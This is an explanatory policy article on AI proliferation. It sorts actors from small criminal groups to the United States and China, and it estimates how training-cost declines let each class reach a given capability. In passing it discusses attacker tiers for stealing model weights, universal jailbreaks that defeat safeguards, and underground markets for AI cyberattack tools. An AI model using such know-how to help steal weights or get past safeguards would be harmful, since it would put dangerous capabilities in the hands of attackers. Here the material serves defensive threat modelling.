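# How to tell great powers, companies and small groups apart in claims about AI proliferation

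## What a claim about AI proliferation has to specify

AI proliferation is the spread of an AI capability to governments, companies, criminal groups or individuals that did not have it before. The term comes from arms control, where it mostly meant more states getting nuclear weapons. Applied to AI, it expresses the same worry that more actors will get a dangerous technology. The strongest models can find security flaws in widely used software and give expert-level laboratory instructions. Much of the policy debate is about whether such abilities can stay with the few companies that first develop them or will spread anyway.

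According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), over a billion people use conversational AI every week. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, while China has 15%. A claim about who has advanced AI could therefore refer to a handful of firms or to over a billion people, so it has to specify whether "has" means building the models or using them.

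### Making and using a frontier model

The frontier is the highest capability that any existing model has at a given date, so it moves whenever a developer finishes a better model. Frontier models are neural networks, programs that turn an input such as a question into an output by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit in one layer affects the next. The model learns them in training, and the developer ends up with essentially a very large file of numbers.

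The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean huge quantities of text, images and other data. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training with selected examples and rewards for good answers, which takes less computation but a lot of human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

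Training at that scale also takes tacit know-how, which money does not buy directly. People learn it by doing and find it hard to pass on in writing.

Compute means both the processing work and the chips that do it. Training a model takes an enormous amount of compute in one long effort. Running the finished model, called inference, takes a little for each query, and the total grows with the number of users and the length of the reasoning that recent models write out before they answer. An actor can therefore have enough compute to run a model but far too little to train one.

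Most developers of frontier models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access. Customers use the model through an app, or connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API), without receiving the weights. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". They seldom publish the training data and code too, so other people can usually run and alter an open-weight model but not reproduce it from scratch.

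A developer can also get part of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Their student models were already trained, so the figure doesn't show what it takes to build a capable model from scratch. And because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot directly advance the frontier.

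### Actor, capability, route and date

On 7 April 2026 (Willison, 2026), the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing. In the announcement, it warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to actors with no commitment to safe use.

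This is a sensible warning, but it is very hard to check as a prediction because it specifies no actor, route or date. *mythos continues to mystify* (2026), from the trade newsletter Tech Brew, gives a narrower version, that rival models with similar capabilities could be only months away. That claim is about other developers, so it could be true without any criminal group getting close to such a model, and the theft of a copy would not make it true.

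Before a claim about proliferation can be true or false, then, the person making it has to fill in four blanks.

A claim about AI proliferation has to specify **which actor** it concerns. Legal status is a poor guide, since a ministry in a poor country may have fewer resources than a well-funded start-up. Actor classes, meaning groups of actors with similar money, staff, infrastructure and time, are more useful. A "small group" in this sense is a criminal group, terrorist cell, informal team or individual without institutional resources, so a well-funded start-up does not count as one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) found that developers' risk assessments routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker implicit or inconsistent. It also quotes a statement that does specify the actor, in which Anthropic said in February 2026 that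 it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

A claim about AI proliferation has to specify which capability it concerns. The most important distinction, drawn in Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, is between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A fixed capability is one held constant for comparison, such as what the best model could do in April 2026. Someone worried about terrorists cares about a fixed level, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, because the attack would do the same harm even if better models existed by then. Rivalry between great powers depends mainly on who is at the frontier. The same policy can therefore be hopeless for one purpose and reasonable for the other. In Toner's example, export controls on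 chips will not stop a person from stacking eight processors in a basement, but they might limit how many players can assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier training run may need.

The two kinds of target also explain how people can draw opposite conclusions from the same trend. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a case in which a large investor in compute, a secondary company and an individual each keep their spending constant while training gets cheaper. The large investor reaches some "Capability X" first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor's models can do considerably more. So "everyone is catching up" is true of Capability X even though the leaders are still ahead at the frontier. The case is an illustration with no measured dates, and it assumes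 that actors can use only what they train themselves, an assumption the paper later relaxes.

The harm possible at a fixed level of capability can vary. Defenders with newer models may find and repair the flaws that an older model could exploit, and Toner grants that this can work to some extent in some cases. The harm also depends on uplift, which is how much a model improves what an actor can do compared with the tools it already had. A model that greatly helps an amateur may add little to what a national intelligence agency can already do.

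A claim also has to specify how it measures capability. Pilz and colleagues use "performance" for hard metrics, such as a model's error on a test dataset, and "capability" for the problems a model can solve in the world. Performance tends to rise smoothly, but capabilities may appear abruptly, so two models with similar scores on a general test can differ on the one task that the claim is about.

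**By which route.** An actor can reach a capability in at least six ways, and they do not all lead to the same place.

| Route | What the actor ends up with | What it still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Training its own model | A model it built, with the weights | Compute, data, staff and know-how |
| Hiring people who have done it | Know-how, and no model yet | Everything else that training takes |
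| Copying by distillation | Its own model with some of the teacher's abilities | A student model, the teacher's outputs, some compute |
| Theft | A copy of the weights | Machines and skill to run them |
| Published weights | A copy of the weights | Machines and skill to run them |
| Rented access | Use of the model for as long as the host allows | An account and money |

The word "proliferation" sometimes implies a particular route by which AI spreads. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) uses it for a technical trend towards models that are small, hidden, augmented with extra tools, decentralised or open-weight, and so harder for regulators to track. That trend may matter a great deal for a small firm or a criminal, but it has little bearing on whether a rival state can train a frontier model in a large, publicly known data centre.

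**By when.** The lag is the time between the first model reaching a fixed level and a given class of actor being able to reach it. Each class has its own lag, and "the" lag between leaders and followers is shorthand for one of them. A developer may use a model internally for some time before outsiders hear of it, so a lag measured from the announcement can be shorter than one measured from when the model first worked.

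### Four ways of having a capability

People say an actor "has" a model whether it built the model, holds the weights, runs it on its own machines, or uses it through someone else's service. In practice, an actor can easily do some of these without the others, and it can do any of the last three without having built the model.

A group can hold a copy of a large AI model without being able to build one. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about open models. At one byte per parameter the file would be 2.8 terabytes, so anybody with a fast connection and an ordinary external drive could store it. Running the model at a useful speed is harder, because the weights have to be kept in fast memory, which takes many expensive chips working together. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management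 Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and technical expertise, so the risk of misuse at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

An organization can run an AI model without building or training one. For example, a hospital that isn't allowed to let patient records leave the premises can install a smaller open-weight model on an on-site server. It needs a technician and a suitable machine.

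Some actors *use* a model without building, holding or running it. The Glasswing partners are in this position. Anthropic offered them Mythos Preview through its own API and three cloud platforms, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). AAP's press notice *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools for cyberattacks. The buyer may not know which model is inside the tool. Whole countries are in this position too. The United Nations panel describes most member states as dependent on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt.

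These categories are only roughly ordered. Some developers pre-train their models on compute rented from a specialist provider, so an actor can build a model without owning the machines it runs on. Someone who loads downloaded weights onto rented cloud servers falls between using a model and running it, because they can remove its safeguards, but the cloud company still knows the account and can close it. The number of copies also matters. A person who runs one slow copy and a government that runs a hundred thousand both "have" the model, but they can do very different things with it.

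For anyone responding to proliferation, the sharpest distinction is between using a hosted model and holding its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model altogether. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can do none of these things with that copy. Websites that distribute models can still take a file down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though a motivated actor can look for a copy elsewhere.

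### A sentence to test

Here is a claim of the kind that turns up constantly in arguments about AI policy:

> Once one laboratory has a capability, everyone will have it within a year.

It sounds definite, and it does contain a date of sorts. But "a capability" could mean a fixed level or a place at the frontier, "have" could mean any of the four things above, and "everyone" hides the actors altogether. Suppose we take the fixed level to be what the best model could do in April 2026 at finding and exploiting software flaws, and start the clock in that month. The sentence then turns into at least four predictions:

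- **A rival state:** by April 2027, a government with its own AI industry will have a model of that level whose weights it controls, trained at home, and will be able to run it at scale even if every foreign supplier cuts it off.
- **A large company:** by April 2027, a technology company other than the first developer will have trained a model of that level, or will have secured dependable access to one for its products.
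- **A small firm:** by April 2027, a business with a few dozen staff will be able to rent a model of that level, or download and adapt one, at a price it can afford.
- **A criminal group:** by April 2027, a gang without institutional resources will be able to use a model of that level for purposes its developer forbids, for long enough to finish the job.

The claim about the state concerns independence, so a subscription to an American service would not satisfy it. A subscription is enough for the small firm. The criminal group may be able to open an account as easily as the firm can, but it then has to get past the safeguards and avoid detection, or else find model weights and a machine to run them on. If "a capability" means the frontier instead, the claim about the state becomes the much stronger prediction that a year from now the state will match the best model that exists by then.

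A claim that "everyone" will have a capability by some date also has to specify whether it means the first member of a class or a typical one. For small firms, the date that matters is probably when a typical firm can get the capability, but for criminal and terrorist groups it may be when the first group can, since one successful attack could do catastrophic harm.

The four versions also depend on different events. If a developer published the weights of a model at the April 2026 level in January 2027, and several hosting companies offered it cheaply the same week, the small firm's version would become true almost immediately. The criminal group's version would still depend on whether the group could put the model to use. The state's version would remain unsettled, because downloading a foreign model doesn't give a state the ability to train one.

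## Sorting actors by what they can spend, staff and sustain

"State" covers both the United States and countries with almost no AI industry, and "criminal" covers both a teenager with a laptop and a ransomware gang with paid staff. Security researchers already sort attackers by their resources instead, and their schemes apply fairly well to weak actors in AI proliferation but less well to strong ones.

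### RAND's five tiers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, examines how a developer could protect its weights from theft. In consultation with experts, Sella Nevo and colleagues sorted attackers into five "operational capacity" tiers, OC1 to OC5. Each tier sets an upper limit on what an operation can do.

| Tier | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation | What it starts with |
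|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with far less money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's access |
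| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people, including spies and specialists in physical break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

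The five tiers grade operations, and one government can mount operations in all of them. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. So not every hacking attempt by a strong state is OC5.

The staff numbers don't have to be literal either. An operation belongs in OC3 if it is "comparable to" what ten professionals could do, so one person with very good tools could qualify. This matters more now than in 2024 because AI agents can do some of the work that used to need colleagues.

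OC3 and OC4 both have budgets of $100,000 per person, but OC4 has more people, more time and a government that shields them from prosecution. The budgets understate what states can do. RAND points out that state attackers reuse tools and access they have already paid for, so a new operation costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer. A gang with $10 million would probably get less for it than an intelligence agency with the same budget.

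RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published two years later, covers how to protect the techniques and design know-how behind AI models. It reprints the five definitions with the same staff, times and budgets, but adds that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to an actor with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, although an actor without them could sell it to someone better placed. A RAND tier therefore measures how well an operation can break in, but not whether the people behind it could train or run a model.

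### Zhang's six-part profile

RAND puts money, skill, staff and access on a single scale, which it acknowledges is a simplification. Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University separates them by having an analyst rate an actor on six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

Take two invented actors. One is an extremist cell of four people, including a chemistry graduate, who have $20,000 and three months. The other is a cyber unit of several hundred people in a wealthy state's intelligence service. Their profiles might look like this:

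| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest | Extremist cell | Intelligence unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | S1 prompts a model through existing interfaces; S2 runs its own; S3 builds tools and workflows around models; S4 alters weights; S5 makes breakthroughs | S1 | S4 |
| Prior knowledge of the harmful field | P1 none; P2 knows the concepts and can follow protocols; P3 has some expertise and can plan; P4 works and troubleshoots independently; P5 has mastery | P3 | P4 to P5 |
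| Organisation | C1 up to four people doing everything; C2 four to 12 with an informal leader; C3 12 to 30 with defined roles; C4 30 to 100 under central command; C5 over 100 with institutional memory | C1 or C2 | C5 |
| Infrastructure | I1 what anyone can get; I2 restricted resources through someone else; I3 its own purpose-built facilities; I4 large, lasting facilities | I1 | I4 |
| Money | F1 under $1,000; F2 to $50,000; F3 to $1 million; F4 to $10 million; F5 above that | F2 | F5 |
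| Time | T1 under a day; T2 to a week; T3 to a month; T4 to six months; T5 longer | T4 | T5 |

Zhang based the money tiers on what past attackers spent. In one study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than about $50,000 (all figures are in 2026 dollars). The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. Money also matters to an actor that only rents a model. Zhang cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models solved more cyberattack tasks when the testers paid for more tokens.

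The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. For physical attacks, Zhang uses 272 terrorism cases from an American dataset, in which a quarter of the plots took 20 days or less to prepare and a quarter took 286 days or more. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses the time intruders spend in a network before anyone notices them, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. This leaves out everything they did before getting in. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats both datasets as rough proxies.

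The main advantage of a profile is that it can show an actor as strong in some areas and weak in others. Zhang describes a radicalised microbiology researcher working alone, and a five-person criminal gang with moderate funds and little knowledge of its targets. The researcher already has the scientific knowledge and might want help with planning, whereas the gang would want a model to fill gaps in what it knows. The label "moderately capable actor" would fit both and would not help anyone design a test.

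The tiers are harder to apply than they look. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which is S1 by definition, but rates them S2. The gang rents its infrastructure, yet it gets I3, which is for actors that own theirs. My invented cell of four fits both C1 and C2 by size, so the analyst has to decide whether it has a leader. Giving a range seems wiser than arguing over a single tier.

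The top ratings are also too broad for questions about training. Everything above $10 million is F5, so Aum Shinrikyo and the United States government get the same rating. I4 covers high-security biological laboratories, cyber operations centres and frontier-scale compute, although a state can easily have one of these without the others. Zhang's profile therefore can't separate the actors that could pay for a frontier model from those that couldn't, though this does little harm in a study of terrorists and criminals.

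### Which attackers developers have in mind

Many AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would lead them to add safeguards or withhold a model. Zhang read the frameworks of twelve developers as they stood on 21 April 2026 and copied out every description of an attacker who might use a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

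Magic gives the fullest description of an attacker, who has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate and spends three months and $1 million on compute. Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft and OpenAI give at least the level of education or experience of some attackers, but say little about their money or time. Google DeepMind and Meta mostly use relative terms, such as "low to medium resourced actors" and "a group with extensive resources". Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI describe no attacker. Even the more specific developers leave gaps. Anthropic, which withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, described no cyberattacker in the documents that Zhang surveyed.

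Readers can attach very different sums to relative terms such as "well-resourced". RAND puts "well-resourced terrorist organizations" in OC3, where the ceiling is $1 million. Anthropic now uses "well-resourced" for a team with millions. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "well-resourced state actors", but presumably means much more than either.

The survey could cover only developers that had published something. In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the research nonprofit METR, listed six companies that had signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments but not yet published a framework, including Mistral AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI. Zhang notes that Minimax and DeepSeek, both major developers of open-weight models, have largely not described the attackers they worry about. They arguably have the most reason to do so, since they can't withdraw a model after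 people have downloaded it.

Developers' safety frameworks are vague about more than attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which also assessed twelve developers, found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice of every peer would score 54%, three times the current median.

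Some of these documents have changed since Zhang's survey or are about to change. Anthropic has revised one of its weapons thresholds. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Zhang read the version introduced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which already defines its main levels by the harm a model makes possible. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open new routes.

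For cyberattacks, a Critical model is one that can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The definition doesn't specify who the attacker is. That is reasonable up to a point, because the user's skill matters less when the model does nearly all the work, but someone still has to obtain the model, pay to run it and choose a target.

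### The actors behind Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which differ mainly in which actors they concern. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July and is the latest in METR's *Published company policies*.

A model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help individuals or fairly small teams with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to make or obtain and then use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation, reports that Mythos Preview has probably crossed this threshold.

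CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Here Anthropic assumes a "well-resourced team", and a footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team do everything from design to dissemination without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world, as the team would have had to do with no AI models better than those of 2023.

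The actor in Anthropic's more demanding threshold has changed over time. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026 its example was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It revised the threshold again on 26 May to track the threat more closely. Anthropic risk assessments from different years may therefore concern different actors.

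For CB-1, Anthropic also asks the industry to take precautions against opportunistic thieves. For CB-2, it suggests security roughly at RAND's level 4, which is meant to withstand OC4 operations.

Google DeepMind also remarks in version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain the most help with such weapons are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft, even at the OC3 level. Anthropic similarly said in May 2025 that large numbers of users were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft.

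If that is right, weak actors mostly depend on what others rent out, publish or leak, so better security for model weights would mainly stop strong actors. It could also keep the weights from weak actors by stopping a capable thief who would have passed them on, a possibility that neither developer's argument rules out.

### Actors that fit their labels badly

Suppose a start-up has 30 employees and $2 billion from investors. Its headcount matches that of a mid-sized militant group in Zhang's scheme, but it could pay for several frontier training runs. If some of its employees have trained frontier models before, the small staff may hardly matter. Calling the company a "small firm" would group it with businesses that could never attempt such a run.

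Criminals protected by a state are harder to classify. Ten hackers whose government tolerates them in return for favours might have an OC3 staff and budget, but they also have the legal cover that RAND associates with OC4. Zhang's profile has no attribute for legal cover because it deliberately excludes an actor's affiliations. It would reflect the protection only indirectly, for example through a longer time horizon for a gang that does not have to fear arrest.

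A state can spend heavily on cyber operations and have little computing power. RAND cites a claim that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, enough to fund at least 40 operations at the OC4 ceiling. But like every state other than the United States and China, it has at most a small share of the world's AI supercomputing power. North Korea could therefore be a serious threat to a developer's weights while being far from able to train a comparable model itself.

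Some criminals and terrorists also have far more resources than a small group does. Aum Shinrikyo could fund a weapons programme on the scale of a corporate research project. The ransomware gang Conti spent about $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services, according to a news report that Zhang cites. Such organisations belong with funded research groups when judging what they could acquire, even though their aims differ.

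### Five working classes

Five broad classes are enough for claims about proliferation. They continue upwards from where Zhang's money tiers stop, and they count both what an actor owns and what it can draw on from its backers. The United States and China form their own class because each government can use contracts or the law to draw on the leading developers on its territory.

The figures are rough. When an actor's resources point to different classes, the resource it would run short of first on the route in question decides its class. North Korea, for instance, belongs with the other states if the claim is about training, but its hackers may justify treating it as a stronger actor if the claim is about theft.

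| Class | Money | Staff | Infrastructure | How long it can keep going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China as states | Billions; up to $1 billion for one priority operation | Thousands, including intelligence and military specialists | State facilities, plus access to the largest domestic AI data centres | Decades |
| Companies at the frontier | Hundreds of millions or more for one model | Teams that have already trained frontier models | Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, owned or rented | Years, while investors and customers pay |
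| Other states and large companies | Tens of millions to billions | Many skilled people, but few with experience of frontier training | Data centres, usually well short of frontier scale | Years |
| Small firms and funded research groups | About $1 million to tens of millions | Around ten to a few hundred | A few machines of their own or a rented cluster | Months to years, while funding lasts |
| Small groups and individuals | Usually under $50,000, seldom over $1 million | One to about a dozen | Consumer machines, rented servers and ordinary accounts | Days to months, occasionally longer |

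## Estimating who can train a model of a given level, and when

Training a model of a fixed level gets cheaper every year, so an actor that can't afford it today may be able to later. How much later depends on the actor's budget and how fast the price falls. A reader with estimates of both can check a claim like "small firms will be able to build this within two years" with simple arithmetic.

The arithmetic covers only actors that train their own models. Many actors will get the same ability sooner by downloading, copying, stealing or renting a model.

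### Why the same money buys more each year

The "Capability X" example from Pilz and colleagues rests on a simple account of training costs. The number of computing operations a dollar buys depends on the price of chips, and the quality of the AI model those operations produce depends on the training methods. Each year, a dollar buys more operations and each operation achieves more.

This lowers the price of any given level of performance, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). It also means that any fixed budget, including the leader's, buys a better model than before (the performance effect). In 2017, for example, it cost over $1,000 to train a program that classified the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, so people with far less money could train such a program, and people who still had $1,000 to spend could train a better one.

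The example assumes that every actor's spending stays constant and that efficiency gains reach everyone equally. Both assumptions are wrong, and correcting them would change the waiting times, but they make the calculation easier to follow.

### The waiting time

Suppose the first model to reach a level cost C to train, and the cost of reaching that level falls by a factor g each year. After t years the cost is C/g^t. An actor with a budget of B can afford it once that cost has fallen to B, which happens after

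t = ln(C/B) / ln(g) years.

Suppose a model of a given level costs $300 million to train today, an illustrative figure for a frontier training run. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, the price falls by a factor of g = 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year. An actor with $30 million needs the price to fall tenfold, which takes ln(10)/ln(4.2), or about 1.6 years. The table also gives the wait for two smaller budgets, and for a slower and a faster fall in price.

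| Training budget | Wait if g = 2 | Wait if g = 4.2 | Wait if g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million (a large company or well-funded start-up) | 3.3 years | 1.6 years | 0.8 years |
| $1 million (a small firm) | 8.2 years | 4.0 years | 1.9 years |
| $10,000 (a small group) | 14.9 years | 7.2 years | 3.4 years |

Because the formula uses logarithms, a mistake about C matters much less than a mistake about g. If the level really costs $600 million, every wait in the middle column grows by only six months. But the small group's wait ranges from three to fifteen years, depending on which value of g is right.

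The formula also gives the budget an actor needs to train a model of this level by a given date. To train one within a year, an actor needs at least C/g, which is $150 million, $71 million or $15 million at the three rates. Most small firms and nearly all criminal groups can't afford even the lowest figure, which assumes that training gets twenty times cheaper each year. The claim that everyone will have a capability within a year is therefore false for them if "have" means "have trained".

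An actor whose budget is growing waits less, because the budget's annual growth factor multiplies g. A start-up that has $1 million today and triples its budget every year would wait about 2.3 years instead of 4.0.

### What happens when the leaders spend more

Leading AI developers' budgets have grown. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI of the chip and energy costs of a frontier model's final training run. Those costs have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and 3.5 a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest single runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

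If leaders' spending grows 2.4 times a year, the level they reach next year will cost them 2.4 times as much as this year's level did. If the cost of reaching a given level also falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, an actor with a fixed budget falls a further ln(2.4)/ln(4.2) years, or about 0.6 years, behind the leaders each year.

The small firm with $1 million, for instance, reaches today's frontier level in 4.0 years. In three years, the leaders will be spending about $4.1 billion on a training run, and the firm will match the resulting model 5.8 years after they finish it. The firm eventually reaches every level, but it advances at only about 62% of the leaders' pace.

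These numbers are also sensitive to the assumed spending growth and g. If spending grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, the lag grows by nearly 0.9 years per year. If spending grows by a factor of 2.4 a year but g is only 2, the lag grows by about 1.3 years per year. If power shortages or disappointed investors stopped the leaders from raising their budgets, the lag would stop growing.

### How fast training gets cheaper

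The hardware part of g is fairly uncontroversial. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the compute available per dollar from AI chips doubled about every two years, a factor of about 1.4 per year. Most of the dispute is about training methods and data, usually discussed as "algorithmic progress".

The usual figure of 3x a year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed to pre-train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3x based on the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The agreement supports the 3x figure less than it seems to, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the other two measure different things.

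*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a common capability scale. To separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, it uses families of Meta models that differ in size but share a design. The estimated gain from better methods is 4x or 5x a year, depending on the family, with 95% intervals of 1x to 10x and 2x to 10x respectively.

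A much higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research nonprofit. For each of several capability levels, the paper picks out models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. Across these lines, the compute needed to reach a given level falls 16x a year at the median and 60x in a weighted average. The author expects a fall of about 20x over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

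This method measures how quickly followers can reach a level that others have already reached, which is what we need to know to estimate the waiting time. But each line passes through only a handful of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay, notes that the method has sometimes produced absurd rates, including 30,000x a year. Developers may also have tuned newer models to do well on tests, which would make the gains look larger than they are in ordinary use.

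Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", also complicates these estimates. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. If later models in a dataset were distilled, part of the measured progress comes from copying stronger models that someone else paid to train. Distillation can't explain all of the progress, though, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast progress.

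The essay's author collected earlier estimates and found that, with their error bars, they run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. His own guess is 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The lowest central estimate among the recent ones is about 2.1x, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). For a small firm with $1 million and a level that costs $300 million today, the estimates give these waits:

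| Estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | g, with chips at 1.4x | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1x | 2.9 | 5.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 3x | 4.2 | 4.0 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4x to 5x | 5.6 to 7 | 2.9 to 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI (author's guess) | 10x | 14 | 2.2 years |
| MIRI | 16x to 60x | 22 to 84 | 1.3 to 1.8 years |

Actual prices offer a rough check because they reflect both hardware and methods. The image classifier became 200 times cheaper in four years, which is a g of 3.8. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which is a g of 3.2. Woodward and Rogoyski write that a model costing tens of millions of dollars in 2023 could be replicated for single-digit millions in 2026. That is a roughly tenfold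 drop in three years, or a g of about 2.2, although part of their evidence comes from a commercial website.

For an actor that starts from scratch, a g between 2 and 7 therefore seems easier to defend than 20. The higher rates may be right for an actor that can train on a stronger model's outputs. Someone planning defences against a dangerous capability might still use a high rate, since preparing too early is probably less harmful than preparing too late.

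### Gains that small budgets may not get

Using a single value of g means assuming that a new method helps a $10,000 training run as much as a $100 million one, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason to doubt. It attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measures (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

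Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025) reports similar results. Josephson's team tested several improvements on a model with about 165 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Three improvements that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5x. He estimates that methods that need large amounts of compute give a gain of 10x to 50x or more.

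If this is right, the price of a fixed level should fall quickly at first and then more slowly as the run needed to reach it gets smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that g is 4.2 until the price falls to $30 million, 3 from there to $1 million, and 2 from there to $10,000. The small group's wait then rises from 7.2 years to 11.3, while the wait for an actor with $30 million doesn't change. Estimates that use a single g are therefore least reliable for the smallest actors.

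The evidence for this is also limited. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* went up to about 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23, a hundred thousand times larger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test whether gains depend on scale. Epoch AI also notes in its essay that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than methods that need scale.

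Secrecy can also delay small actors. In the extended version of their paper, Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to widen their advantage by keeping some advances secret. If new methods reached everyone else a year late but new chips arrived on time, each wait at a g of 4.2 would grow by about nine months.

### Whether small budgets catch up in ability

The lag in years can grow without the gap in what models can do growing too. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that models trained on small fixed budgets will end up nearly as good as the best ones, even if the leaders keep raising their spending exponentially.

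Their argument uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better. They take the loss of a well-designed training run to be

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

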